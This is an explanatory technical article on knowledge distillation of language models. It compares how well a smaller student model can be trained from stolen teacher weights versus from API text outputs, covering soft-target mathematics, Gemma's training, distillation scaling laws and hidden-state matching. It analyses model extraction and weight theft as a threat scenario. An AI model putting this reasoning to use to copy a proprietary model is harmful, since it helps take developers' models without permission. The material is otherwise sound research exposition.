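# Distilling a smaller model from stolen weights and from API outputs

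## What weights reveal and what an API reveals

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so it costs less to run and works on less powerful hardware. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained a single small model to imitate a large ensemble of models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its present name and usual mathematical form. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) adapted it to translation models, which generate whole sentences. Developers of large language models now routinely distil their own models, according to a statement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

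How closely a student model can match its teacher depends partly on what its trainer can observe. Someone who has the teacher's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, can compute everything the teacher computes. A customer of its API, the paid interface through which software sends prompts and receives answers, mostly gets text. A few lines of mathematics partly show how much better or cheaper a small student becomes when its trainer has the weights.

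### From logits to a training loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given a prefix, meaning all the text so far, it computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, normally 1. To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats the calculation.

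Suppose a teacher gives four possible next tokens, A, B, C and D, probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens them to 0.43, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.12. Lowering it towards zero puts all the probability on A. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so someone with the full list of probabilities can recover everything about the logits that matters for training, at any temperature.

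Distillation uses the teacher's probabilities as soft targets. With p for the teacher and q for the student, the loss at one position is the cross-entropy:

soft-target loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

This cross-entropy equals the forward KL divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so minimising one minimises the other. Ordinary training on text replaces the teacher's whole distribution with the one token that appears, and the loss becomes −log q for that token.

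Hinton and colleagues showed that the gradient of the soft-target loss with respect to each of the student's logits is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, the student's probability minus the teacher's, divided by the temperature. Because these gradients shrink as 1/T², they multiply the soft loss by T² when they combine it with an ordinary loss on correct labels. At very high temperatures, the method reduces to matching the teacher's logits, which was Caruana's approach.

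"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" raises the temperature to soften a confident teacher's probabilities. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one image of a 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and another 2 might get the reverse. Those ratios show which 2s resemble which other digits, but at a temperature of 1 they barely affect the loss. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained without distillation or regularisation made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also had to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20. In translation, Kim and Rush tried temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2 and found that 1 worked best.

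### Five kinds of access

The kinds of access form a ladder, and each row of the table below includes what the rows above it offer.

| Access | What it shows at each token | What it adds for training a student |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | The token the software drew | Fine-tuning on the teacher's text |
| Text with a few probabilities | The log-probabilities of the k likeliest tokens as well | Partial soft targets |
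| Full probabilities | A number for every token in the vocabulary | Exact soft targets at any temperature |
| Hidden states | The vectors computed at each layer | Extra targets inside the network |
| Parameters | All of the above, for any input | A student cut from the teacher itself, and queries without limit or observer |

The order shows what each kind of access permits, but not how much each step adds, which may vary widely. Kim and Rush briefly tried one step by training the student to match the teacher's topmost hidden layer before the usual training. The results were comparable to standard distillation, and they dropped the idea. A thief would get the hidden states and parameters together anyway. With the parameters, one can also make the student by pruning the teacher, which means removing some of its layers or neurons. Nvidia built its Minitron models this way.

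The table leaves out two complications. Text from an API may be incomplete, since many vendors withhold or summarise the reasoning trace that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI has tested how much this weakens a student model. However, any student can train on text, whereas training on the teacher's probabilities (soft targets) requires a student with the same vocabulary or some mapping between the two vocabularies.

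### Why shrink a model one can already run

A thief who can run the teacher already has its full abilities, so a student is useful only because it takes less compute to run and is easier to distribute. Hinton and colleagues also wanted models that were easier to run, because training can be slow and use enormous computation, while a service with many users has strict limits on delay and compute.

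Kim and Rush measured how much faster a distilled student can translate. Their English–German teacher had 221 million parameters and translated 101.9 words per second on a graphics processor using beam search, which keeps several of the best partial translations at each step. An 84-million-parameter student translated 1,051.3 words per second with similar quality using greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest word each time. The teacher reached 425.5 words per second with greedy decoding, so the smaller network accounts for a speedup of about 2.5 times and the simpler decoding accounts for the rest of the tenfold gain. On a Samsung smartphone, the student translated 8.8 words per second, while the teacher would not open.

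The same applies at the scale of current models. At one byte per parameter, a hypothetical teacher with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte and needs a server with many accelerators, while a student with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. People can copy such a file freely and run it without a data centre, and no one can recall it. The student has a further value for an API customer, who, unlike a thief, would have no other version of the model.

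### The four tokens again

Suppose a student gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. This distribution is too spread out, so training should raise the probability of A and lower the others.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Loss if this token is the sample | Gradient from soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.92 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.20 | +0.05 |
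| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.61 | +0.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.30 | +0.05 |

The soft-target loss is 1.127 (with natural logarithms). Of this, 1.033 is the teacher's entropy, which no student can remove, and the remaining 0.094 is the KL divergence. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a single evaluation of the teacher is enough to raise A's logit and lower the other three in the right proportions.

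A sampled token gives a much cruder signal. If the teacher outputs D, the loss is 2.30 and the gradient on D is −0.90, a strong push upwards, even though the student already gives D twice the probability it should have. This happens in one draw out of twenty on average. In the other nineteen, the gradient on D is +0.10, a mild push downwards. The average gradient is 0.95 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.05, which matches the table. The averages for A, B and C also match.

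So the sampled gradient is correct on average, but each sample is noisy. Its variance, summed over the four tokens, is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 0.565, while the squared length of the true gradient is 0.055. Averaging about ten samples at this prefix would therefore reduce the noise to the size of the signal. As the student approaches the teacher, the true gradient shrinks toward zero but the variance of each sample stays the same, which suggests that soft targets help most late in training.

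Sampling looks worse still as a way to read off the teacher's probabilities. The standard error of an estimated probability p after n draws is √(p(1 − p)/n). For D, a standard error of 0.01 requires

n = 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475

draws, all from the same prefix. The holder of the weights gets the exact number from one pass through the model. Rarer tokens are harder. An error of 0.01 is a fifth of D's probability, and the same relative precision for a token with a probability of 0.001 takes nearly 25,000 draws.

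The figure of 475 exaggerates the handicap of a student that trains on text, though. The student doesn't need an accurate estimate at every prefix, because it uses the same parameters for millions of similar prefixes and the noise averages out across them. The handicap also depends on how concentrated the teacher's distribution is. When the teacher puts 0.99 on one token and 0.01 on another, the variance is about 0.02 instead of 0.565, and a single sample conveys nearly all of the distribution. Similarly, Hinton and colleagues write that soft targets provide much more information per example than hard targets when the soft targets have high entropy. Passages of code or arithmetic with only one correct continuation should therefore gain less from soft targets than open-ended prose.

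### Why sampled text leads to the same student

The averaging in the example holds for whole texts. Let P(y) be the probability that the teacher writes the text y in answer to a given prompt, and Q(y) the student's probability for the same text. The forward KL divergence is an average over texts the teacher writes:

KL(P‖Q) = E[log P(y) − log Q(y)], with y drawn from P

The student's parameters appear only in log Q(y), so the gradient with respect to those parameters is

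∇KL(P‖Q) = −E[∇ log Q(y)], with y drawn from P

Each text sampled from the teacher supplies one term of that average, −∇ log Q(y), which is the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning on that text. Its expected value is the forward-KL gradient, so it is an unbiased estimate of that gradient. Kim and Rush write their sequence-level loss as an average over samples from the teacher in a footnote to their paper.

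Because log Q(y) is a sum over tokens, a trainer who has the teacher's probabilities can use soft targets at each position. Averaging the sampled-token gradient over the teacher's next-token probabilities gives the soft-target gradient at that prefix. The trainer can therefore use this average instead of the gradient from one sampled token, which reduces the noise at that position without changing the expected gradient. Some noise remains because the prefixes are still sampled. Over a full text, the total noise usually falls, but not always, because the token drawn at one position also determines the prefixes that follow.

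According to this argument, the probabilities let a student learn more from each query. A student trained on enough fresh text approaches the same optimum as one trained on soft targets, even if it is too small to match the teacher and can only reach the closest fit. The argument holds only under several conditions.

The text must be sampled from the teacher at a temperature of 1, with no tokens excluded from sampling. Sampling at a temperature of 2 teaches the student the flattened distribution, and a setting that discards the least likely 5 per cent of outcomes removes D. Kim and Rush deliberately departed from this condition by using beam search. They wanted the student to learn the teacher's distribution over whole translations, but the sum over all possible translations was intractable, so they trained the student on the single best translation that beam search could find. *Understanding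 Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes this as distillation over sentences with the temperature approaching zero.

Kim and Rush measured the effect of the change of target with BLEU, which scores translations by their overlap with human translations (higher is better). With greedy decoding, the 84-million-parameter student scored 14.7 after ordinary training and 18.9 after training on the teacher's best translations. Yet its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the reference text, rose from 8.2 to 22.7. The student also gave its greedy output 16.9 per cent of its probability on average, up from 0.9 per cent. Kim and Rush argue that a small network does better to concentrate on the teacher's preferred answers than to use parameters to model the whole space of translations. If so, the forward-KL optimum is not always the best target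 for a small student, and training on text alone can produce a more useful model.

The supply of text must also be large. A student trained repeatedly on a small fixed set of samples will fit those samples rather than the distribution behind them. Hinton and colleagues measured overfitting on a small dataset with an 85-million-parameter speech recogniser. Trained on 3 per cent of the data with ordinary labels, it overfitted and reached 44.5 per cent accuracy on frames of speech, even though they stopped training at the best moment. With soft targets on the same 3 per cent, it reached 57.0 per cent, close to the 58.9 per cent of the model trained on all the data.

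The gap of 12.5 points probably overstates what a text-only student would lose. The ordinary labels in that test came from transcripts, while the soft targets came from a network that had also trained on the other 97 per cent of the data. Labels sampled from that network's predictions would have carried some of the same knowledge, with added noise.

### Where text is not enough

The equivalence fails for the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's distribution:

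KL(Q‖P) = E[log Q(y) − log P(y)], with y drawn from Q

Forward and reverse KL divergence penalize different errors. Suppose a student gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.149 and 0.001, so that it almost never produces D. Its forward KL divergence is 0.156 and its reverse KL divergence is 0.056. Forward KL heavily penalizes the student for leaving out anything the teacher does. Reverse KL penalizes omissions less and penalizes text that the student would write and the teacher would not. Reverse KL can therefore be the better choice for a student too small to copy everything.

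To train on reverse KL, the student writes a text y, and the trainer computes log Q(y) from the student. The trainer also needs log P(y), the teacher's log-probability for that text, which an API that returns only new text does not provide. Repeated sampling is a poor way to estimate it. In the example, 20 draws from the prefix miss D 36 per cent of the time, which gives an estimated probability of zero and no usable logarithm. Sampling is infeasible for a text of hundreds of tokens.

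In on-policy distillation, the student writes text and the teacher gives feedback on it. For the Qwen3 models, this feedback relied on the teacher's token probabilities. An API that returned log-probabilities for text the customer submits would be enough for a basic version. Anyone with the weights has the complete distribution at each token, which makes the training less noisy. Without log-probabilities, an API customer can still ask the teacher to grade or correct the student's work, but a grade is coarser than a probability for every token.

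### Fair comparisons and borrowed evidence

An experiment that isolates the value of access must hold four things fixed: the teacher model, the student's design and starting weights, the training data, and the total computation. Matching the data means using the same prompts and the same source for the text the student trains on. The total computation must include the teacher's share, because soft targets require either running the teacher on every training token or storing a large number of probabilities. With the 50,000-word vocabulary of Kim and Rush's English–German models and two bytes per number, saved distributions for a billion tokens would fill 100 terabytes.

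"Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation" shows how easily a comparison of training signals can also change the training text. On English–German translation, the 84-million-parameter student scored 15.4 BLEU with greedy decoding when trained with word-level soft targets, and 18.9 when trained on the teacher's translations. The soft targets applied to human translations, so the two students differed in training text as well as in signal, and the gap doesn't show that text is a better signal than probabilities.

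The same table offers a cleaner comparison between students trained only on the teacher's translations and students trained on those translations plus soft targets. Adding soft targets changed the 84-million-parameter student's BLEU score by −0.2 with greedy decoding and −0.1 with beam search. The corresponding changes were −0.2 and +0.7 for a 49-million-parameter student, and +0.9 and +0.8 for an 8-million-parameter Thai–English student. Only the smallest student gained with both decoding methods, and it also had by far the least data, 90,000 sentences against 4 million. These figures don't test the unbiased-gradient argument directly, because beam-search text is not a temperature-1 sample. They are an early indication that once a student has good text from the teacher, the teacher's probabilities add between zero and one BLEU point.

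News coverage up to mid-November 2026 contains no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The nearest case is an early October breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts, but named no frontier developer's closed weights among them.

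The evidence on how much weights help with distillation comes from developers who distil their own models and from researchers who distil open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers' results may overstate what a thief could do, because a thief may have only the parameters and the code to run them. A frontier developer also has its training corpus, the prompts from later stages of training, a tested recipe and often a smaller model from the same family that shares the teacher's vocabulary. Hinton and colleagues found that the teacher's original training set works well for training the student, and Kim and Rush ran their teacher on the sentences it had been trained on.

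It is uncertain how much the missing data would matter. A thief can have the teacher write new text, and soft targets can make up for gaps in the material. In one of the MNIST experiments, the student was trained without any 3s. It made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias term for "3" was too low. After Hinton and colleagues raised it, the student got 98.6 per cent of the threes right.

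However, they chose the adjustment based on test-set performance, and a thief could not do that for a skill without examples to test it on. A student trained only on 7s and 8s still had an error rate of 13.2 per cent after a similar correction. Researchers who distil open-weight models usually lack the original training data too, so their position is closer to a thief's than any owner's is. But their teacher models are seldom the strongest of their day.

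## Gemma and training on a teacher's token probabilities

Google's Gemma models have open weights and are meant to run on phones, laptops and single accelerators. Since 2024, Google DeepMind has trained most of them to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher model. It does this during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of web pages, code and articles. In this phase, the teacher supplies soft targets for existing text rather than writing new text.

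Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the soft-target loss at a temperature of 1 as the training objective. The 2-billion-parameter model trained this way on 2 trillion tokens, and the 9-billion model on 8 trillion. The 27-billion model trained on 13 trillion tokens without a teacher. Google DeepMind wanted the richer targets to make up for a limited supply of text. Longer training improves small models only slowly, and recent ones had needed up to 15 trillion tokens to gain 1 or 2 per cent.

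### What the teacher added in Gemma 2

To measure the effect of training with a teacher, Google DeepMind trained two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens each. The version trained from scratch averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and the version with a 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 67.7. Both runs were ten times longer than the compute-optimal length, which gives the best model for a given training budget, so stopping the from-scratch model too early doesn't explain the 7.4-point gain.

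A second test kept the 7-billion-parameter teacher and varied the student's size. It measured perplexity (lower is better). The last column shows each improvement as a reduction in loss, calculated as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities.

| Student | From scratch | With the teacher | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 23 | 21 | 0.09 |
| 400 million | 19 | 17 | 0.11 |
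| 1 billion | 17 | 15 | 0.13 |

The 400-million-parameter model trained with a teacher matches the 1-billion-parameter model trained without one. The gain seems to grow with the student, but the perplexities are published as whole numbers, and rounding alone could put the smallest student's reduction anywhere between 0.05 and 0.14. The table supports Google DeepMind's more modest reading that the gain persists as the student grows. The teacher stayed the same size, so it went from 35 times the student's size to 7 times, and the test can't separate the effect of that ratio from the effect of student size.

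The taught run also used more computation than the untaught run, although both trained on 500 billion tokens. Processing a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. Training the 2-billion-parameter student therefore takes about 12 billion operations per token, and scoring the same token with the 7-billion-parameter teacher adds another 14 billion. With the same amount of computation as the taught run, the untaught model could have trained on nearly 1.1 trillion tokens, which would probably have narrowed the 7.4-point gap.

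Google DeepMind also compares the finished 2-billion-parameter model with its Gemma 1 predecessor. The new model averages 50.0 on eight benchmarks, against 44.0 for the old one, and was trained on 2 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion. This is weaker evidence that the teacher helped, because the architecture also changed between the two generations.

### 256 samples per token

All four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, were trained with a teacher model. Their vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, so storing the teacher's full probability distribution at two bytes per number takes 524 kilobytes for each token of training text. For the 14 trillion tokens used to train the largest model, this would take more than 7 exabytes.

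In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the trainer samples 256 vocabulary entries at each position according to the teacher's probabilities, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales the sampled ones to sum to one. At five bytes per entry, this takes 1.3 kilobytes per position instead of 524 for the full vocabulary. If the draws are independent, a token with a probability of 0.01 is missing from the sample at about 8 per cent of positions and one with a probability of 0.001 at 77 per cent, so the student's target is approximate and often omits unlikely tokens.

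An API customer could in principle copy this scheme by sampling the next token 256 times after the same prefix and using the frequencies as soft targets. In the example with tokens A to D, that would cut the variance of the gradient from 0.565 to 0.002. But the customer would have to repeat the sampling at every position of every document, while someone with the weights can run each document through the teacher once and get the distributions at all positions.

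Someone with the weights can also keep the exact distribution, including its tail, while moving much less data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes transferring only the teacher's hidden state at each position and rebuilding the logits on the receiving side with a copy of the teacher's output head, the matrix that turns hidden states into logits. According to the report, DeepSeek-V4 does the same. For a teacher with the dimensions of Gemma 2's 27-billion-parameter model, this means transferring 4,608 numbers per token instead of 256,128, about 56 times fewer.

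Google DeepMind also uses soft targets to compress Gemma 3. It stores each parameter with fewer bits, then trains the compressed copy for about 5,000 steps with the original model's probabilities as the target. At four bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model shrinks from 54.0 to 14.1 gigabytes. A thief with stolen weights could do this instead of training a student, but this kind of compression shrinks a model by a factor of about four at most, so a trillion-parameter model would still take up some 500 gigabytes.

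Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's. It gives no further detail on distillation and doesn't compare the models with any trained without a teacher. Google DeepMind says the smallest Gemma 4 model, with 2.3 billion effective parameters out of 5 billion total, roughly matches Gemma 3's 27-billion model. The smaller model scores 60.0 on MMLU Pro, a test of academic knowledge, where the Gemma 3 model scores 67.6. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, it scores 37.5 and the Gemma 3 model scores 20.8. However, Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning before answering and Gemma 3 does not, so the teacher's contribution can't be determined from these scores.

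### When a teacher is worth its compute

The Gemma comparisons hold the number of training tokens fixed and leave out the compute the teacher requires. Published results before 2025 also disagreed on whether pretraining with a teacher helps: Gemma and some other model families improved, but at least one study found that the student got worse. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when a teacher helps. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, using separate parts of the collection for teachers and students. The students trained only on the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, which gave the best results.

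Their starting point is the usual scaling law for a model trained without a teacher:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L is the cross-entropy on held-out text, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The law for a distilled student is:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α′ + B/D_S^β′)^γ′

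L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher on the same text. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached without a teacher, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are further fitted constants. The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a term for how badly the student imitates it. The last factor shrinks as the student gets more parameters or tokens, so a student with unlimited amounts of both matches its teacher exactly. A limited student can do better than its teacher when the teacher is weak. The teacher's size and training length affect the student only through L_T, so a small teacher trained for a long time can teach as well as a larger one with the same loss. The law fits the experiments to within about 1 per cent.

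Whether distillation pays depends on which costs the student's trainer has to bear. Busbridge and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| Case | Cost of training the teacher | Cost of scoring the text |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Ignored | Ignored |
| Teacher inference | Ignored | Counted |
| Teacher pretraining | Counted | Ignored, because the trainer reuses stored scores |
| Teacher pretraining and inference | Counted | Counted |

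When the budget includes training the teacher, ordinary training gives the better student at every budget. Busbridge and colleagues find this unsurprising, since otherwise training through a second model would beat training directly on the text. When the teacher already exists, distillation gives the better student up to a certain amount of compute or data, after which ordinary training catches up. This threshold rises with the size of the student.

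A plausible explanation for the crossover is that soft targets remove the noise of single tokens but also pass on the teacher's mistakes. As training goes on, the noise averages out even without soft targets, while the mistakes remain.

A thief doesn't have to train the teacher but still has to run it, so theft falls under the "teacher inference" case. The best case would apply only if the thief stored the scores and used them to train many students. Running the teacher can add a lot of compute. At roughly 2 operations per parameter to run a model on a token and 6 to train it, scoring a token with a 27-billion-parameter teacher takes as much compute as training a 9-billion-parameter student on it. A hypothetical teacher that used a trillion parameters for every token would take about 42 times as much compute to run as an 8-billion-parameter student takes to train. Many large models are mixtures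 of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the teacher used 50 billion per token, the ratio would fall to about 2.

These thresholds apply to predicting web text. A frontier model also gets abilities from later training on private data and on tasks with checkable answers. A thief who passed the threshold wouldn't need the teacher for general pretraining, but wouldn't get those abilities by training on more web pages. The law is also based on teachers far smaller than any frontier model.

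### Why a stronger teacher can give a worse student

In some of the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, improving the teacher helped the student up to a point and then began to harm it. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It follows from the form of the law. For a fixed student, and away from the bend between the law's two regimes, the formula behaves like

L_S = L_T + K / L_T^c

where K is smaller for a more capable student. A better teacher lowers the first term and raises the second. With invented constants, c = 5 and K = 48.8 for a small student and 24.4 for a larger one, the losses come out as follows.

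| Teacher's loss | Small student's loss | Larger student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 3.08 | 2.94 |
| 2.5 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| 2.2 | 3.15 | 2.67 |

The small student does best with the middling teacher, while the larger one still benefits from the strongest. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best teacher loss of (cK)^(1/(c+1)), so the best teacher gets stronger as the student does. In the law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted, the best teacher's loss likewise falls as a power of the student's size.

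They also found that the KL divergence between teacher and student grew with the teacher's ability in every case. A student with too little capacity can't reproduce the distribution it is trained on, and it ends up predicting real text worse than if it had learned from a simpler teacher. The gap is in how well each model can learn, which size only partly indicates.

Longer training lets a student learn more, so it should favour stronger teachers. Google DeepMind found this with Gemma 3 when it trained one student design with either a small or a large teacher for different lengths of time. The small teacher was better for short runs and the large one for long runs. It suspects that earlier researchers preferred small teachers because they used short runs, in which a poor teacher's regularising effect outweighed a good teacher's knowledge.

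Someone who stole a frontier model to train an 8-billion-parameter student might well have a teacher stronger than is best for that student. The thief could compensate by training for longer, or by first distilling a mid-sized model to use as the teacher. An API customer would probably have the same problem, since a student trained on enough sampled text approaches the same closest fit to the teacher as one trained on soft targets. If so, the capacity gap limits both students by about the same amount.

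### The need for a shared vocabulary

Soft targets assign probabilities to tokens, and different models' tokenizers can split the same text into different tokens. Suppose the teacher's tokenizer splits "running" into "run" and "ning", while the student's keeps the word whole. The teacher then makes two predictions where the student makes one, and neither of the teacher's distributions can serve as the target for the student's prediction.

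The problem is slight when the teacher and student come from the same model family. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of backdoors in distilled models, used a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to teach a 1-billion-parameter one. The teacher has 262,208 output slots, while the student's vocabulary has 262,144 entries. Of the 64 extra slots, 63 correspond to no token and one stands for an image, so the experimenters dropped all 64 and rescaled the teacher's remaining probabilities.

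When the teacher and student come from different families, a trainer can compare the probabilities they give to whole stretches of text. If the teacher splits "running" into two tokens and gives "run" a probability of 0.5 and then "ning" one of 0.8, it gives the word 0.40 through those two tokens, and the trainer can push the student's probability for its single token towards 0.40. This recovers the teacher's probability for the word in the text, but not for the alternatives, which carry most of the extra information in a soft target. To get those, the teacher would have to score each of the student's candidate tokens as a string. Someone with the weights could do that for a few dozen likely candidates, but hardly for a vocabulary of 262,000. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) avoids the problem by working with sentences instead of tokens,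 so the teacher and student can come from different families.

A complete theft would probably include the tokenizer, because a model is of little use without the table that links its token numbers to text. The thief could then give a new student the teacher's vocabulary, but in a very small student this would take up a large share of the parameters. The vocabulary accounts for 302 million parameters in Gemma 3's 1-billion-parameter model, or 30 per cent, against 5 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter one. The thief would also lose the benefit of starting from an existing open-weight model with a different tokenizer.

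Google DeepMind has neither problem because Gemma 3 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0, one of the company's larger commercial models. If a developer publishes small models that share a tokenizer with its closed ones, someone who stole the closed weights could download a compatible student.

### Soft targets against the same teacher's text

The Gemma 2 ablation and the main comparisons by Busbridge and colleagues compare training on soft targets with training without a teacher, so they don't measure what a thief gains over an API customer. The cleanest test of that would give one student the teacher's whole distribution at each position of a web page, and the other a single token sampled from that distribution.

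The Gemma 2 numbers still allow a rough inference about that design. In ordinary pretraining, the next word is a sample from the distribution of human text after that prefix, and the teacher's distribution is an imperfect estimate of that distribution. A student trained on tokens sampled from the teacher would therefore face about as much noise as a student trained from scratch, and would also pick up the teacher's mistakes, so it should predict human text no better. On this reasoning, the advantage of soft targets over sampled tokens on the same web pages is at least as large as the reductions in loss of 0.09 to 0.13. The advantage could be smaller if a teacher's tokens are easier for small students to learn from than human ones, as Kim and Rush's translation results suggest they might be.

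The crossover in the scaling law, however, should not appear when soft targets are compared with sampled tokens. Ordinary training overtakes distillation because it doesn't inherit the teacher's mistakes, but both students in this comparison would. With more fresh tokens, the soft-target student's lead should shrink towards zero.

An API customer, however, buys answers and explanations rather than next-token predictions for web pages. Those answers include worked solutions and well-formed responses that the web mostly lacks, so a student trained from scratch on web text is a poor proxy for one trained on API outputs. Google DeepMind used teacher-written answers too, even though it had access to all of the teacher's probabilities. After pretraining, it fine-tuned Gemma 2 on prompts whose answers came mostly from a larger teacher, and combined this with distillation on the student's own text.

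*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) points to a remaining weakness of training on text. Its students were trained on a teacher's long reasoning, sampled at more than one temperature to cover more of what the teacher can write, but they still had trouble matching the teacher's distribution over whole sequences. The proposed remedy is to choose the training text more carefully, by comparing the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the same sentences. This makes the methods used with the two kinds of access more similar, but the selection requires the teacher's probabilities, which an API that returns only text doesn't supply.

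Methods compared as logits against text can also differ in more than the training signal. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) compares training on the teacher's logits with a method that uses only the teacher's discrete outputs and trains the student through LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. A performance gap between two such students would reflect both what they learned from and how much of the network could change.

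## Matching hidden states and the compute-matched test of 2026

The Gemma students learned only from their teachers' output probabilities. Someone with the weights can also read the hidden states, the vectors inside each layer, and train a student to reproduce them. This worked well for small models of an older kind. In a 2026 comparison at equal compute, adding this to logit distillation gave almost no improvement.

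### Pairing layers and bridging widths

A student usually has fewer layers than its teacher, so the trainer decides which teacher layer each student layer should copy. In *Pre-trained Summarization Distillation* (2020), a student with three decoder layers copied teacher layers 3, 7 and 11, counting from zero. The student's vectors are usually shorter too. For *GoiBERT* (2026), a pair of compact Vietnamese models, the trainers gave each layer of one student a matrix that converts its 384-number vectors to the teacher's length of 768. Training adjusts these matrices along with the student, which doesn't need them afterward.

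Let h_S,m be the student's vector at layer m, h_T,φ(m) the teacher's vector at the paired layer φ(m), and Wₘ the matrix between them. The squared-error version of the loss at one token is:

L_hidden = Σₘ ‖Wₘ h_S,m − h_T,φ(m)‖²

The trainer adds it to the ordinary next-token loss and the soft-target loss:

L = β·L_data + α·L_logits + γ·L_hidden

Here β, α and γ are weights that the trainer chooses. If γ is too large, the student may use too much of its limited capacity to copy vectors and become worse at predicting text. *Demystifying Low-Rank Knowledge Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also raises this risk.

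Some trainers use 1 − cos(Wₘ h_S,m, h_T,φ(m)) instead, which compares only the directions of the two vectors. If the teacher's vector is (3, 4) and the projected student vector is (0.3, 0.4), the cosine loss is zero because they point the same way, but the squared error is 20.25. If both vectors are first scaled to length 1, the squared error is exactly twice the cosine loss.

A third option needs no matrix. Centered kernel alignment, which *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) sets out, compares how similar the tokens of a text are to one another inside each model. For n tokens, this gives an n-by-n table for the teacher, K_t, and another for the student, K_s, whatever their widths. The score is

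CKA = tr(K_t K_s) / √(tr(K_t K_t) · tr(K_s K_s))

and the student trains to bring it close to 1.

The choice of layers to match seems to matter little. *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares several ways of pairing teacher and student layers and finds that they all perform similarly, and better than no matching.

### Why it looked strong for encoders

Adriana Romero and colleagues introduced hidden-state matching in 2015 with FitNets, which were image classifiers. They first trained the lower part of the student to match a middle layer of the teacher, then trained the whole student on the teacher's outputs.

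Researchers then applied hidden-state matching to BERT, an encoder that reads a whole passage at once and produces a vector for each token. Other software uses these vectors to classify or search text. TinyBERT (2020) matched logits, hidden states and attention maps, the tables that record how much each token draws on every other token. MiniLM (2020) matched relations among the value vectors, which attention mixes together. These and similar studies reported consistent gains.

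One plausible reason is that an encoder's hidden states are the output its users want. Matching them can also help when the student and teacher have different vocabularies. In *Knowledge Distillation of Russian Language Models with Reduction of Vocabulary* (2022), the students had smaller vocabularies than the teacher, which complicates logit matching. The best of the smallest students learned from hidden states and ordinary masked-word prediction, without soft targets.

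Text generators such as Gemma, GPT and Claude are decoders. Their users want the output text, and the hidden states matter only for producing it.

### How the 2026 study kept compute equal

Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), all at Google DeepMind, tested the method on decoders trained from scratch. ICML 2026 lists their paper, *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, as *A Compute-Matched Study of Hidden Layer Distillation for LLM Pre-Training*.

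The researchers trained their own teacher instead of using a released Gemma model. It had the design of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 but a vocabulary of 32,000, which reduced it to 3.4 billion parameters, and it was trained on 106 billion tokens of C4, a collection of English web pages. The students had 123 million and 735 million parameters and started from random weights. The smaller one trained on up to 108 billion tokens, 54 times the compute-optimal amount for its size, and the larger on up to 168 billion, 12 times the optimal amount for its size.

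They compared four kinds of training:

- next-token prediction without a teacher
- logit distillation mixed with next-token prediction
- the same mixture with a hidden-state term added throughout
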